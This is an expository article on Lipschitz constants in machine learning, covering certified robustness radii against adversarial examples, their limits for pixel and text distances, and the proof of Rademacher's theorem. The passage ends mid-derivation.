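# Lipschitz continuity and Rademacher's theorem in machine learning: robustness guarantees and gradient-based explanation

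## What is a Lipschitz constant, and what is an adversarial example?

A function is Lipschitz continuous, or simply Lipschitz, if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest multiple that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on robust neural networks, traces the condition to Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a professor at Bonn. He wrote down a more general form of it in an 1864 study of Fourier series and a decade later used it to say when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

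Lipschitz continuity has two uses in machine learning. First, if we know a classifier's Lipschitz constant, we can compute a size below which changes to an input provably leave the prediction unchanged. Second, a Lipschitz function has a derivative at almost every point by Rademacher's theorem, which researchers often cite when they use gradients to explain a model's output.

### A network as a function

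An image classifier takes a vector of numbers as input. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, the vector contains 784 brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network computes one score per class from this vector and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If the scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "horse", the network predicts "cat" with a margin of 0.5.

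Between the input and the scores the network alternates two operations. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W and adds a vector b (an affine map), then applies a simple function, the activation, to each entry of the result. Training sets the entries of W and b. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write the whole network as a composition, here with two activation steps:

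F(x) = T₂(σ(T₁(σ(T₀(x)))))

where each T is an affine map and σ is the activation. The activation that matters most here is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero.

We call each entry that goes through a ReLU a unit, and say that a unit is on when its entry is positive. If we fix which units are on, every ReLU multiplies its entry by 1 or 0, so the whole network is a single affine map. With n units there are at most 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so a ReLU network consists of finitely many affine maps, each valid on its own region of inputs. The regions have flat sides, and the graph of a score is made of flat facets that meet along creases. Such a function is usually called "piecewise linear", although "piecewise affine" would be more exact. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*,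 also prove the converse, that any continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces can be computed by some ReLU network.

The number of regions is finite but may grow exponentially with the number of layers, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). For a single input variable, Arora and colleagues construct networks with k hidden layers of w units each whose graphs have wᵏ pieces. With ten layers of two units, or twenty units in total, the graph has 1,024 pieces.

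Two much smaller networks are worth keeping in mind, because they make good test cases for claims about gradients. The first has two units:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

At x = 3 this is 3 − 0, and at x = −3 it is 0 − 3. So g(x) = x for every x. The graph is a straight line, although each of the two units has a kink at 0; the kinks cancel. The second network computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

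The ReLU adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger, and otherwise adds nothing. Petersen and Zech write the x₂ term as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), so three units are enough. The output has a real crease along the line x₁ = x₂, because it equals x₁ on one side and x₂ on the other.

### The distance between two images

Whether a change is small depends on how one measures it, and most of the literature uses one of two distances. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The l-infinity distance is the largest change in any single pixel.

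Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7). If every pixel becomes brighter by 0.1, the l-infinity distance between the original and the changed image is 0.1 and the l2 distance is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. If only one pixel becomes brighter, by 0.2, both distances are 0.2. The two changes are therefore equally large in l2 distance, but the second is twice as large in l-infinity distance.

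The l2 and l-infinity distances can differ more on images with more pixels. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 has an l-infinity size of 0.1 but an l2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A proof that covers every l2 change up to 0.5 on such an image covers l-infinity changes only up to 0.5/28, or about 0.018. A robustness figure therefore means very little unless it states which distance it uses.

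### Slope and the Lipschitz constant

Writing ‖·‖ for the chosen measure of size, the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

For a function of one variable, dividing both sides of the inequality |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| by |x − y| turns the left side into the steepness of the straight line joining two points of the graph. L is the smallest upper bound on the steepness of all such lines.

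Let f(t) = ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(t − 1). Its graph is flat to the left of 0, has slope 1 between 0 and 1, and has slope 3 to the right of 1. The line joining the points at t = 0 and t = 2 rises from 0 to 4, so its slope is 2, the average of the two slopes it spans. An average of slopes can't exceed the largest one, so L = 3. The function has no derivative at 0 or 1, but the definition of a Lipschitz constant doesn't require one.

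The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity taken only over inputs in a stated region. The function above has slope 1 everywhere within 0.5 of t = 0.5, so its local constant there is 1. If the region extends to a distance of 1, it includes part of the steep piece, and the local constant rises to 3. Some functions have only local constants. For example, t² grows steeper without limit, but its constant between −1 and 1 is 2.

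With many input variables, the slope is replaced by the gradient, the list of partial derivatives with one per input feature. On a piece where a score equals w·x + b, the gradient is w, and a change δ in the input changes the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along w. So under the l2 distance, the Lipschitz constant of an affine score is the length of its gradient. Under l-infinity, the worst δ moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so the constant is the sum of the absolute weights.

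The l2 constant of a ReLU network's score is the largest gradient length among all its pieces. A straight line from x to y crosses finitely many pieces, and on each stretch the score changes by at most the length of the stretch times the length of the gradient there. Adding these bounds shows that the total change is at most the distance from x to y times the largest gradient length. For g, the constant is 1. For max(x₁, x₂), the gradient is (1, 0) on one side of the crease and (0, 1) on the other, so the constant is again 1.

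Every ReLU network is therefore Lipschitz, since a finite set of gradient lengths has a largest member. Brau and colleagues extend this result to all feed-forward networks made of standard layers other than attention layers. After ordinary training, though, nobody knows the value of the constant, and a network of useful size has far too many pieces to inspect one by one.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

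An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model makes a mistake. The correct answer must stay the same, so redrawing a 3 until it becomes a 7 does not count. Petersen and Zech's definition requires a "ground-truth" classifier to give the same label before and after the change.

The systematic study of such inputs began in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered classifiers that compute one number and call the input malicious if the number is positive. They assumed that this function has a gradient almost everywhere. Their attacker lowers the number by repeated small steps against the gradient, and moves the input back whenever it goes beyond a set distance from the original. They tested the attack on detectors of malicious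 PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, each represented by its keyword counts. They allowed the attacker only to add keywords, because it is hard to remove any without breaking the file. A linear support vector machine, a classifier with one weight per keyword, almost always failed after five to ten additions.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because the gradient descent used to attack them stalled. Far from the boundary between the two classes, their output was nearly flat, so the gradient was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards harmless files, the networks failed far more often.

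Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same weakness in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong class, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by the l2 norm, that made the network assign x + r to that class while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. They produced pictures that AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, labelled "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

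In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial changes caused far more errors than larger random noise. One small network had a test error of 1.64%. Changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (the l2 distance divided by 28) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on those images. Changes computed against one network also caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data and enlarged the changes computed against the first to size 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of the resulting images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

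Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise mainly from the linear nature of networks, rather than from nonlinearity and overfitting, as earlier explanations had suggested. A simple calculation makes this plausible and shows why the direction of a change matters so much. If a score is linear in 784 pixels, every weight has size 0.1, and each pixel shifts by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. If each pixel's direction is random instead, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.14.

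Petersen and Zech prove a matching result for a two-class ReLU network that picks the class by the sign of a single score. A step against the gradient flips the prediction once its length exceeds the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the gradient. The step must stay inside the current linear piece and leave the true class unchanged. A short step is therefore enough when the score is small and the gradient is long.

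Szegedy and colleagues had already drawn the connection to Lipschitz constants. They treated AlexNet as a chain of layers and bounded its Lipschitz constant by multiplying the bounds for each layer. For a layer of the form ReLU(Wx + b), the constant is at most the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, because ReLU never moves two points further apart. For AlexNet's eight layers with weights they computed 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, whose product is about 793,000, and they concluded that instability can arise as early as the first layer. They noted that a large upper bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, but a sufficiently small one shows that none do, which is the fact later certificates rely on.

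### Defences with and without a proof

Most defences proposed over the following decade were tested but not proven to work. The best known is adversarial training, which searches at each training step for the most harmful change within a small ball around every training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error there. The search is approximate, so it may miss the most harmful change. Brau and colleagues describe how other defences of this kind, such as filters that clean the input first, repeatedly held against known attacks until a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakened them. The flat networks in the PDF experiment had already shown that a network can remain vulnerable even when an attack fails.

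A certifiable defence gives each prediction a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the prediction provably cannot change. Exact verification can certify a radius, but it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which in practice rules it out for large ones. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, which requires a lot of computation, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, a radius can be computed from a single evaluation of the network.

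Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are separate properties. A network may resist every small change even if nobody can prove that it does. With a linear classifier, we can calculate the exact distance from an input to the boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

To compare defences, researchers fix a radius and report the certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least that size. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 620 of those have a certified l2 radius of 0.5 or more. Its ordinary accuracy is 90%, and its certified robust accuracy at 0.5 is 62%. If the best known attack, limited to the same distance, succeeds on 150 of the 900, the model still classifies 75% of the test images correctly under that attack. Its true robust accuracy is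 therefore between 62% and 75%, and a better attack or a sharper proof would narrow that range.

The gradient's length limits how fast a score can change, and its direction is the one an attacker follows. Many people also want to use the gradient to explain which pixels mattered. That leaves two questions. If a network's Lipschitz constant is at most L, what does this guarantee about a prediction? And if the network has a gradient at almost every input, how far does that justify using the gradient as an explanation?

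## How does a Lipschitz bound guarantee a prediction, and what does it leave out?

A classifier's prediction changes only when another class's score exceeds the leading one. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the gap between any two scores can shrink per unit of distance the input moves. Dividing the gap between the top two scores by this constant gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change.

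### From the constant to a radius

Let F(x) be the vector of all class scores at input x, and suppose that F is L-Lipschitz under the l2 distance, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most L. If an attacker adds a change δ to the input, the score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖. Call the change in the leading score a and the change in a rival's score b. Both are entries of the same vector, so they share one budget:

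a² + b² ≤ (L‖δ‖)²

If the leading score changes by a and the rival score by b, the gap between them changes by a − b. The Lipschitz bound gives a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖², and (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), so the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. It shrinks this much only if the leading score falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival score rises by the same amount. If the leading score instead falls by the full L‖δ‖, the rival score cannot change, and the gap shrinks by only L‖δ‖.

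Every rival starts at least one margin behind. None can draw level as long as √2 · L‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin, which gives

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) that a prediction cannot change within a radius of margin/(√2 L), where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores and L is the Lipschitz constant. If those scores are 3.0 and 2.2 and L = 1, the margin is 0.8 and the radius is 0.8/1.414, or 0.566. At that distance, the worst case brings both scores to 2.6. With L = 10, the radius falls to 0.057. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors in a real program can undermine the guarantee.

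If we know only that each score separately is L-Lipschitz, the leading score can fall by L‖δ‖ while the rival rises by L‖δ‖. The radius then shrinks to margin/(2L), or 0.4 in the example.

The factor also depends on the distance. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) states the bound for all lp distances, which take the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the changes. If the same distance is used for inputs and scores, the factor is 2 to the power 1 − 1/p. This is √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity, where the output distance is the largest change in any one score, so both scores can move by the full amount.

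### A constant for each pair of classes

The prediction depends only on the gap between scores, so bounding the gap directly can give a much tighter bound than bounding the scores. For example, the scores 10x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − x₂ both rise steeply with x₁, but at the same rate, so x₁ has no effect on the prediction. The gap is 2x₂, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. Bounding each score separately gives two constants of √101, which add up to about 20.1. The Lipschitz constant of the score vector is √200, and multiplying it by √2 to bound the gap gives 20. At a point with x₂ = 1, the gap's own constant certifies a radius of 1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary, while the other two bounds certify only about 0.1.

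*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) bases its certificate on these differences between scores. Tsuzuku and colleagues gave a way to bound the differences' Lipschitz constants in a deep network that takes little computation. If the last layer is affine, each class has its own weight vector. When the rest of the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, the constant for the difference between two classes' scores is at most K times the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

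If the score gap between the predicted class and each other class has its own Lipschitz constant, the certified radius is the smallest ratio of gap to constant. The runner-up doesn't always have the smallest ratio. Suppose its gap is 0.8 with a constant of 1, so the gap can't close within a distance of 0.8. If a third class has a gap of 1.2 with a constant of 2, that gap might close at a distance of 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6.

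Hein and Andriushchenko also made the bound local by taking the largest gradient of the gap inside a ball of radius R around the input, instead of over all inputs. The certified radius is then the gap divided by this local constant, but it can't exceed R, because the gradient may be larger outside the ball. Suppose the gap is 1. If the local constant within 0.3 of the input is 2, the ratio is 0.5, but we can certify only 0.3. If the constant within 0.45 is 2.2, the ratio is about 0.455 and we can certify 0.45. If the constant within 1 is 5, we can certify only 0.2, so R = 0.45 gives the best certificate of the three.

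Local constants can give stronger guarantees than a global one because a good classifier should be nearly flat over large regions and steep only at the borders between classes. A global constant reflects the steep borders even for an input far from any of them. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. However, they computed local bounds only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, because the computation required grows quickly with depth. Tsuzuku and colleagues kept the global constant and trained a 16-layer network to make it small relative to the margins.

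### From l2 to single pixel values

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. An l2 radius of 0.566 covers an equal shift in every number of only 0.0102 (0.566/√3072), or about 2.6 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The same radius also covers a change of 0.5 in a single number, or 127 steps.

Converting an l-infinity guarantee to an l2 guarantee loses just as much. A proof that covers every l-infinity change up to 0.0102 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.0102, because an attacker limited in l2 distance can put the whole change into one input value.

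Guarantees in different norms are hard to compare, as Tsuzuku and colleagues found when they set their results against those of Kolter and Wong, who had used a more computationally intensive method on the same network. Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained a median l2 radius of 1.02 on 28 × 28 images, which guarantees an l-infinity radius of 0.036. Kolter and Wong had reported protection up to 0.1 in l-infinity for more than 94% of their examples. But a pixel value can change by at most 1, so an l2 radius above 1 rules out every single-pixel attack. An l-infinity radius of 0.1 does not rule out all such attacks, so it would be misleading to call either guarantee simply stronger.

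### Only the ratio counts

If we multiply all scores by ten, the margin in the example grows from 0.8 to 8 and the Lipschitz constant from 1 to 10, so the radius is still 0.566. The decision boundary does not move, because each input keeps the same highest-scoring class.

The model's confidence does change. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, scores of 3.0 and 2.2 give the winner a probability of 69%. Multiplying both scores by ten raises that probability to 99.97%. A high probability is therefore not evidence of robustness.

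*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to show that temperature scaling does not change the certified radius. This standard method divides all scores by one number after training so that the probabilities match how often the model is right. It can correct overconfidence, but enlarging the radius requires changing the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant during training.

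Brau and colleagues illustrate the point with one photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images. A ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier with 56 layers, classified it with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34 on the same photograph, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24. The comparison is sound for this photograph, because the first model fails at a distance of about 0.07 and the second provably does not fail within about 0.24. However, one photograph isn't enough to estimate the average difference.

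### When the bound is exact

With two classes, we can replace the two scores with their difference s, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Suppose s is 1-Lipschitz, and let z be the boundary point closest to x. Since s(z) = 0, |s(x)| = |s(x) − s(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖, so the absolute score is at most the distance from x to the boundary.

The certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary if the score s is the signed distance function, which is that distance with a plus sign on one side of the boundary and a minus sign on the other. The gradient of this function has length 1 wherever it exists, so the score never grows more slowly than the distance. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to have this property. For these classifiers, the certified radius is the size of the smallest adversarial change.

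A 1-Lipschitz score can certify a much smaller distance than the true distance to the decision boundary. Let s(t) = min(t, 1) for a single input number t, with the boundary at t = 0. The score stays at 1 for all t ≥ 1, so the certificate there covers only a distance of 1. At t = 5, the boundary is 5 away.

With more than two classes, Hein and Andriushchenko's bound is exact if every score is linear. But pixel values in real images must stay between 0 and 1. If the closest point on the decision boundary lies outside that range, the smallest valid attack is larger than the bound.

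### What a failed certificate leaves open

If the certified radius is smaller than the distance we care about, an attack may or may not exist. An ordinary network usually has a tiny certified radius, and the cause is mostly the bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues broke the loss into three steps:

- The computed value of L may exceed the true global Lipschitz constant.
- The global constant may exceed the local one around the input.
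- The steepest slope near the input may not continue all the way to the boundary, or may point elsewhere.

They estimated each loss for an ordinary network. They took the global and local constants from the largest gradients they could find, and the smallest attack from DeepFool, a program that searches for the closest point across the boundary. The first step lost a factor of about 40, the second 1.13 and the third 1.82, for a combined factor of about 82. The medians are consistent with this, since the median attack had size 0.97, about 81 times the median certified radius of 0.012.

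After training for large margins relative to L, the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median ratio of the attack's size to the certified radius was 1.72. These estimates are rough, since a search for large gradients may miss the largest one, but they suggest that most of the looseness comes from computing L for a network trained without regard to it. They also weaken the case for using local constants in networks trained this way, where the second factor is close to 1.

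Massena and colleagues note that the certificate is also pessimistic because it treats every movement of the score vector up to length L‖δ‖ as possible, although many may not correspond to any change of the input. They accept the looser guarantee in return for speed.

In segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, for example "road" or "pedestrian", so each pixel has its own margin and radius. To change several pixels' classes at once, an attacker must change the image by an amount whose square, under the l2 norm, is at least the sum of those pixels' squared radii. Suppose four correctly classified pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the attacker may change the image by at most 0.25, which is 0.0625 when squared. Changing the two pixels with the smallest radii requires at least 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and adding a third raises this to 0.09. At most two pixels can therefore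 change class, although three have a radius below 0.25.

### Stable but wrong

The certificate's derivation uses only the scores, not the true label. Brau and colleagues stress that it proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently mistakes a lorry for a car, it will make the same mistake for every image within the certified radius. A picture of random static also receives a certificate.

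A large radius is easy to get if nothing else is required. A classifier that labels every input "cat" has an infinite radius everywhere. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training method would produce such a constant function if the target radius were set extremely large.

Robustness measures usually count only correct predictions. Massena and colleagues set the radius of a misclassified input to zero, and certified robust accuracy likewise does not count such inputs as successes. A classifier that always predicts "cat", one of ten equally common classes, therefore has a certified robust accuracy of 10% at every radius.

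We can check whether a prediction is correct on a test set, where we have the labels, but not on a new image after deployment. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness there would require access to the truth, which no current method comes close to providing. The radius still gives a narrower but useful guarantee. If an attacker can change an image by at most 0.2, and the model's radius at the original image is larger than 0.2, the attacker can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so any error is one the model would also have made on the original image.

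### Changes that the distance misjudges

A certificate covers all changes up to a certain size in one chosen distance, but that distance can be a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. If a vertical white line one pixel wide on a black 28 × 28 image moves one column to the right, 28 pixels turn black and 28 turn white. The l2 distance is √56, or about 7.5, and the l-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. An l2 radius of 1.02 is far too small to cover the shift, although a person would say the picture still shows the same thing. Small rotations cause the same problem, because a certificate covers them only if they hardly change the pixel values.

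A model can also make the opposite error of keeping its prediction when the correct label changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same l2 size was imperceptible. A model that keeps its prediction under every change of that size will miss the replacement, but allowing the prediction to change at that distance may also let imperceptible noise change it.

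A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. Suppose we had a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Given one labelled example per class, we could then classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the closest example.

A certificate based on pixel distance is still worth having, even if it covers only changes so small that they plainly should not matter. Pixel distance describes these changes well enough, and a classifier that fails on them is faulty by any definition. Brau and colleagues add that the proof of the certificate works for any distance, as long as one can bound the scores' Lipschitz constant with respect to it.

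### Models that are too stable

A larger radius is not always better. If a change within the radius turns a correctly classified 3 into a 5, the certificate guarantees that the model will misclassify the 5. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance adversarial example. The attacker changes the true class while the prediction stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

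The researchers tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test image by up to 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers also altered images by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. At least 70% of the labels were for the same new digit in 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-altered ones.

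The researchers then ran a model that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019, with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at an l-infinity distance of 0.4. It predicted the original test label for 96% of the automatically altered images, but its predictions matched people's labels for only 63% of them. For the images altered by hand, they matched for 12%. The proof behind the 87% was mathematically correct, but the figure measured agreement with the original labels, which no longer fitted many of the altered images.

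Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial task, simplified further here, to explain why ordinary test accuracy fails to expose such a model. The true class is the sign of x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5 in the data. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and almost always has the same sign as x₁. A model that uses x₂ as its score is therefore almost always right. Its score is also a signed distance function, so its certified radius of 1 is exact. Yet moving x₁ by 0.6 towards the opposite sign changes the true class but not the model's score. The features disagree in too few test cases for test accuracy to reveal this mistake.

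An l-infinity change of 0.4 is very large. On a 784-pixel image it can amount to an l2 distance of 11.2, about eleven times the median radius that Tsuzuku and colleagues certified, so the experiment does not show that l2 certificates of ordinary size protect wrong answers. But even a small l2 budget can be harmful. On a 3,072-number image, a budget of 0.566 is enough to erase a faint detail that differs from its background by 0.1 in 32 numbers, or about eleven colour pixels. If the class depends on that detail, a certificate of that radius guarantees that the prediction will stay the same after the detail is removed, even though the correct class may have changed.

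Tramèr and colleagues think researchers should choose bounds more carefully, but they doubt that choosing a radius smaller than any change that could alter the true class is enough to prevent excess stability. They trained models against attacks of various sizes, and even those trained against l-infinity changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model on digits whose true class had changed. These digits had been altered by more than the limits used in training, so the models were too stable even outside the region that the training targeted.

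The models agreed with people more often with data augmentation, which trained them on slightly rotated and shifted digits so that they could rely less on accidental regularities. Those trained against large l-infinity changes still did worse than the undefended model.

Hein and Andriushchenko had earlier observed that, with their training method, some adversarial changes had to be so large that the image really did look like another class. They took this as a sign that the model had found the correct boundary. A good certificate should extend to the true boundary and no further, but pixel distances alone can't locate that boundary.

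### Certificates for text

Text needs a different measure of distance, because a letter can't be changed by 0.01 and inserting one changes the length of the input. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the Levenshtein distance for text, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. The distance from "cat" to "cart" is 1, because inserting an "r" is enough.

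Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, use Lipschitz bounds under the Levenshtein distance to certify convolutional text classifiers, which apply the same small set of weights to each stretch of neighbouring characters. The Levenshtein distance compares characters, but the inner layers of a network produce sequences of real vectors, so for these layers they use a related distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to this distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two. They bound each layer's Lipschitz constant under this distance and multiply the bounds. The certificate is again the gap divided by the constant for each pair of classes, rounded down to a whole number of edits. With a constant of 1, a gap of 2.7 guarantees the prediction against two edits, while a gap of 0.9 does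 not guarantee it against even one.

On AG-News, a collection of news items, the paper's most accurate model classified 74.8% of the texts correctly. Its certified robust accuracy was 38.8% at one edit and 13.9% at two. Trying every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants of a text, showed that the model's true robust accuracy at one edit was 62.1%, so the certificate missed more than a third of the texts that were safe. Computing the certificate took about a hundredth of a second per text, against 29 seconds for trying every edit.

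Constraining the Lipschitz constant also lowers accuracy. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, an ordinarily trained model reached 87.2% on held-out data but had a Lipschitz constant of about 129 and no certified predictions. The 1-Lipschitz version reached 66.6%, with 7.2% certified at one edit. Always guessing the more common class would have given 55.7%.

Like the number of pixel changes, the number of character edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing one character turns "not worth seeing" into "now worth seeing", while changing "film" to "movie" takes five edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that longer texts were easier to certify, and suggest that a single character usually matters less to the meaning of a long text.

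Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested networks with a single convolutional layer that processed text one character at a time. Modern language models first group characters into tokens, and one edit can change the grouping. These models also use attention layers, which combine information across tokens and have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form. The researchers name both as obstacles that their method does not yet overcome.

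## What does Rademacher's theorem say?

Hans Rademacher proved in 1919 that if a function f from an open set in n-dimensional space to m-dimensional space is locally Lipschitz, then f is differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume. "Locally Lipschitz" means that every point has a ball around it on which f is Lipschitz. For example, t² is locally Lipschitz even though its slope grows without limit. ReLU is Lipschitz and fails to be differentiable only at 0.

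A set has measure zero, or is a null set, if we can cover it with countably many boxes whose total volume is as small as we like. A line in the plane is one example. The rational numbers are another, even though every interval contains some of them. We can list them as q₁, q₂, … and cover the k-th with an interval of length ε/2ᵏ. The lengths add up to ε, which can be any positive number.

### Approximation by a linear map

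A function f is differentiable at a point a if a single matrix A predicts the effect of every small step h:

f(a + h) = f(a) + Ah + r(h), where ‖r(h)‖/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

When f outputs a single score, Ah is ∇f(a)·h, where the entries of the gradient ∇f(a) are the partial derivatives of f at a. As the step h shrinks, the error r(h) must become small relative to the length of h in all directions at once.

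This is a stronger condition than having partial derivatives. Consider the function

p(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(min(x₁, x₂)) − ReLU(min(−x₁, −x₂))

which a small ReLU network can compute. If both inputs are positive or both are negative, p equals the one closer to zero. If they have opposite signs, p is 0. Along each axis p stays at 0, so both partial derivatives at the origin are 0, and the matrix built from them predicts no change in any direction. Yet p(t, t) = t for every t. A step of (0.01, 0.01) changes the output by 0.01, and shrinking the step doesn't shrink the relative error. In fact p has a derivative at the origin in every direction, because p(tv) = t·p(v), but these derivatives don't fit together into a linear map. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give 0, while their sum (1, 1) gives 1.

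Heinonen (2005), in *Lectures on Lipschitz Analysis*, describes differentiability in terms of zooming in on a point a. Enlarging the graph around a by a factor of 1/t gives the function [f(a + tx) − f(a)]/t. If f is Lipschitz, all these enlargements have the same Lipschitz bound, and some sequence of them converges as t goes to 0. By Rademacher's theorem, for almost every a, the limit is the same for every sequence and is linear.

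Either property can fail at a single point. The function |x| looks the same at every magnification around 0, so the limit exists but has a kink. The function x·sin(log|x|), with value 0 at 0, is Lipschitz because its slope elsewhere never exceeds √2 in absolute value. The slope of the line from the origin to the graph at x is sin(log|x|), which oscillates between −1 and 1 as x approaches 0, so the magnified graphs have no limit.

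### Morrey's proof

The usual proof is due to Charles Morrey. Hajłasz's *Geometric Analysis* gives it in full, and *Rademacher's theorem* in Mathlib, a library of formal proofs for the Lean proof assistant, follows it in a computer-checked version. The proof only needs to treat a single score, because a vector of scores is differentiable wherever all its entries are.

Suppose f is L-Lipschitz and its input is a single number. Then f(x) + Lx never decreases, since f can't fall faster than Lx rises. Henri Lebesgue proved that a function that never decreases has a derivative almost everywhere, so f(x) + Lx does. Subtracting Lx doesn't affect whether a derivative exists, so f also has a derivative almost everywhere.

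If the derivative doesn't exist at some point, the slopes of ever shorter lines from that point have an upper limit larger than their lower limit, so we can choose two rational numbers p < q strictly between these limits. Let E be the set of points for which a given pair p, q works, and let |E| be its length. Around each point of E, the function stretches some arbitrarily short intervals by a factor above q and others by a factor below p. A covering theorem by Giuseppe Vitali lets us pick non-overlapping intervals of either sort that cover almost all of E, so the image of E has a length of at least q|E| and at most p|E|. Since p < q, |E| must be zero. There are countably many rational pairs, so the set of all points without a derivative also has length zero.

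With several input variables, we fix a unit vector v and look at the lines parallel to it. On each line f is a Lipschitz function of one variable, so its derivative along the line exists except on a set of length zero. By Fubini's theorem, we can compute the volume of a set by integrating the lengths of its parallel slices. The set where the directional derivative D_v f fails to exist has slices of length zero, so its volume is zero and D_v f exists at almost every point. Taking v along each axis in turn gives all the partial derivatives, and hence a candidate for the gradient.

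The function p shows why we aren't finished. We still have to prove that D_v f = v·∇f almost everywhere, which Mathlib's documentation calls the hardest step. Morrey moves the derivative from f to a smooth function, for which the formula is already known. Let φ be a test function, meaning that it has derivatives of every order and is zero outside a bounded region. A shift of the integration variable gives

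∫ [f(x + hv) − f(x)]/h · φ(x) dx = −∫ f(x) · [φ(x) − φ(x − hv)]/h dx

The fraction on the left is never larger than L in size, which allows us to take the limit h → 0 inside the integral:

∫ D_v f · φ dx = −∫ f · D_v φ dx

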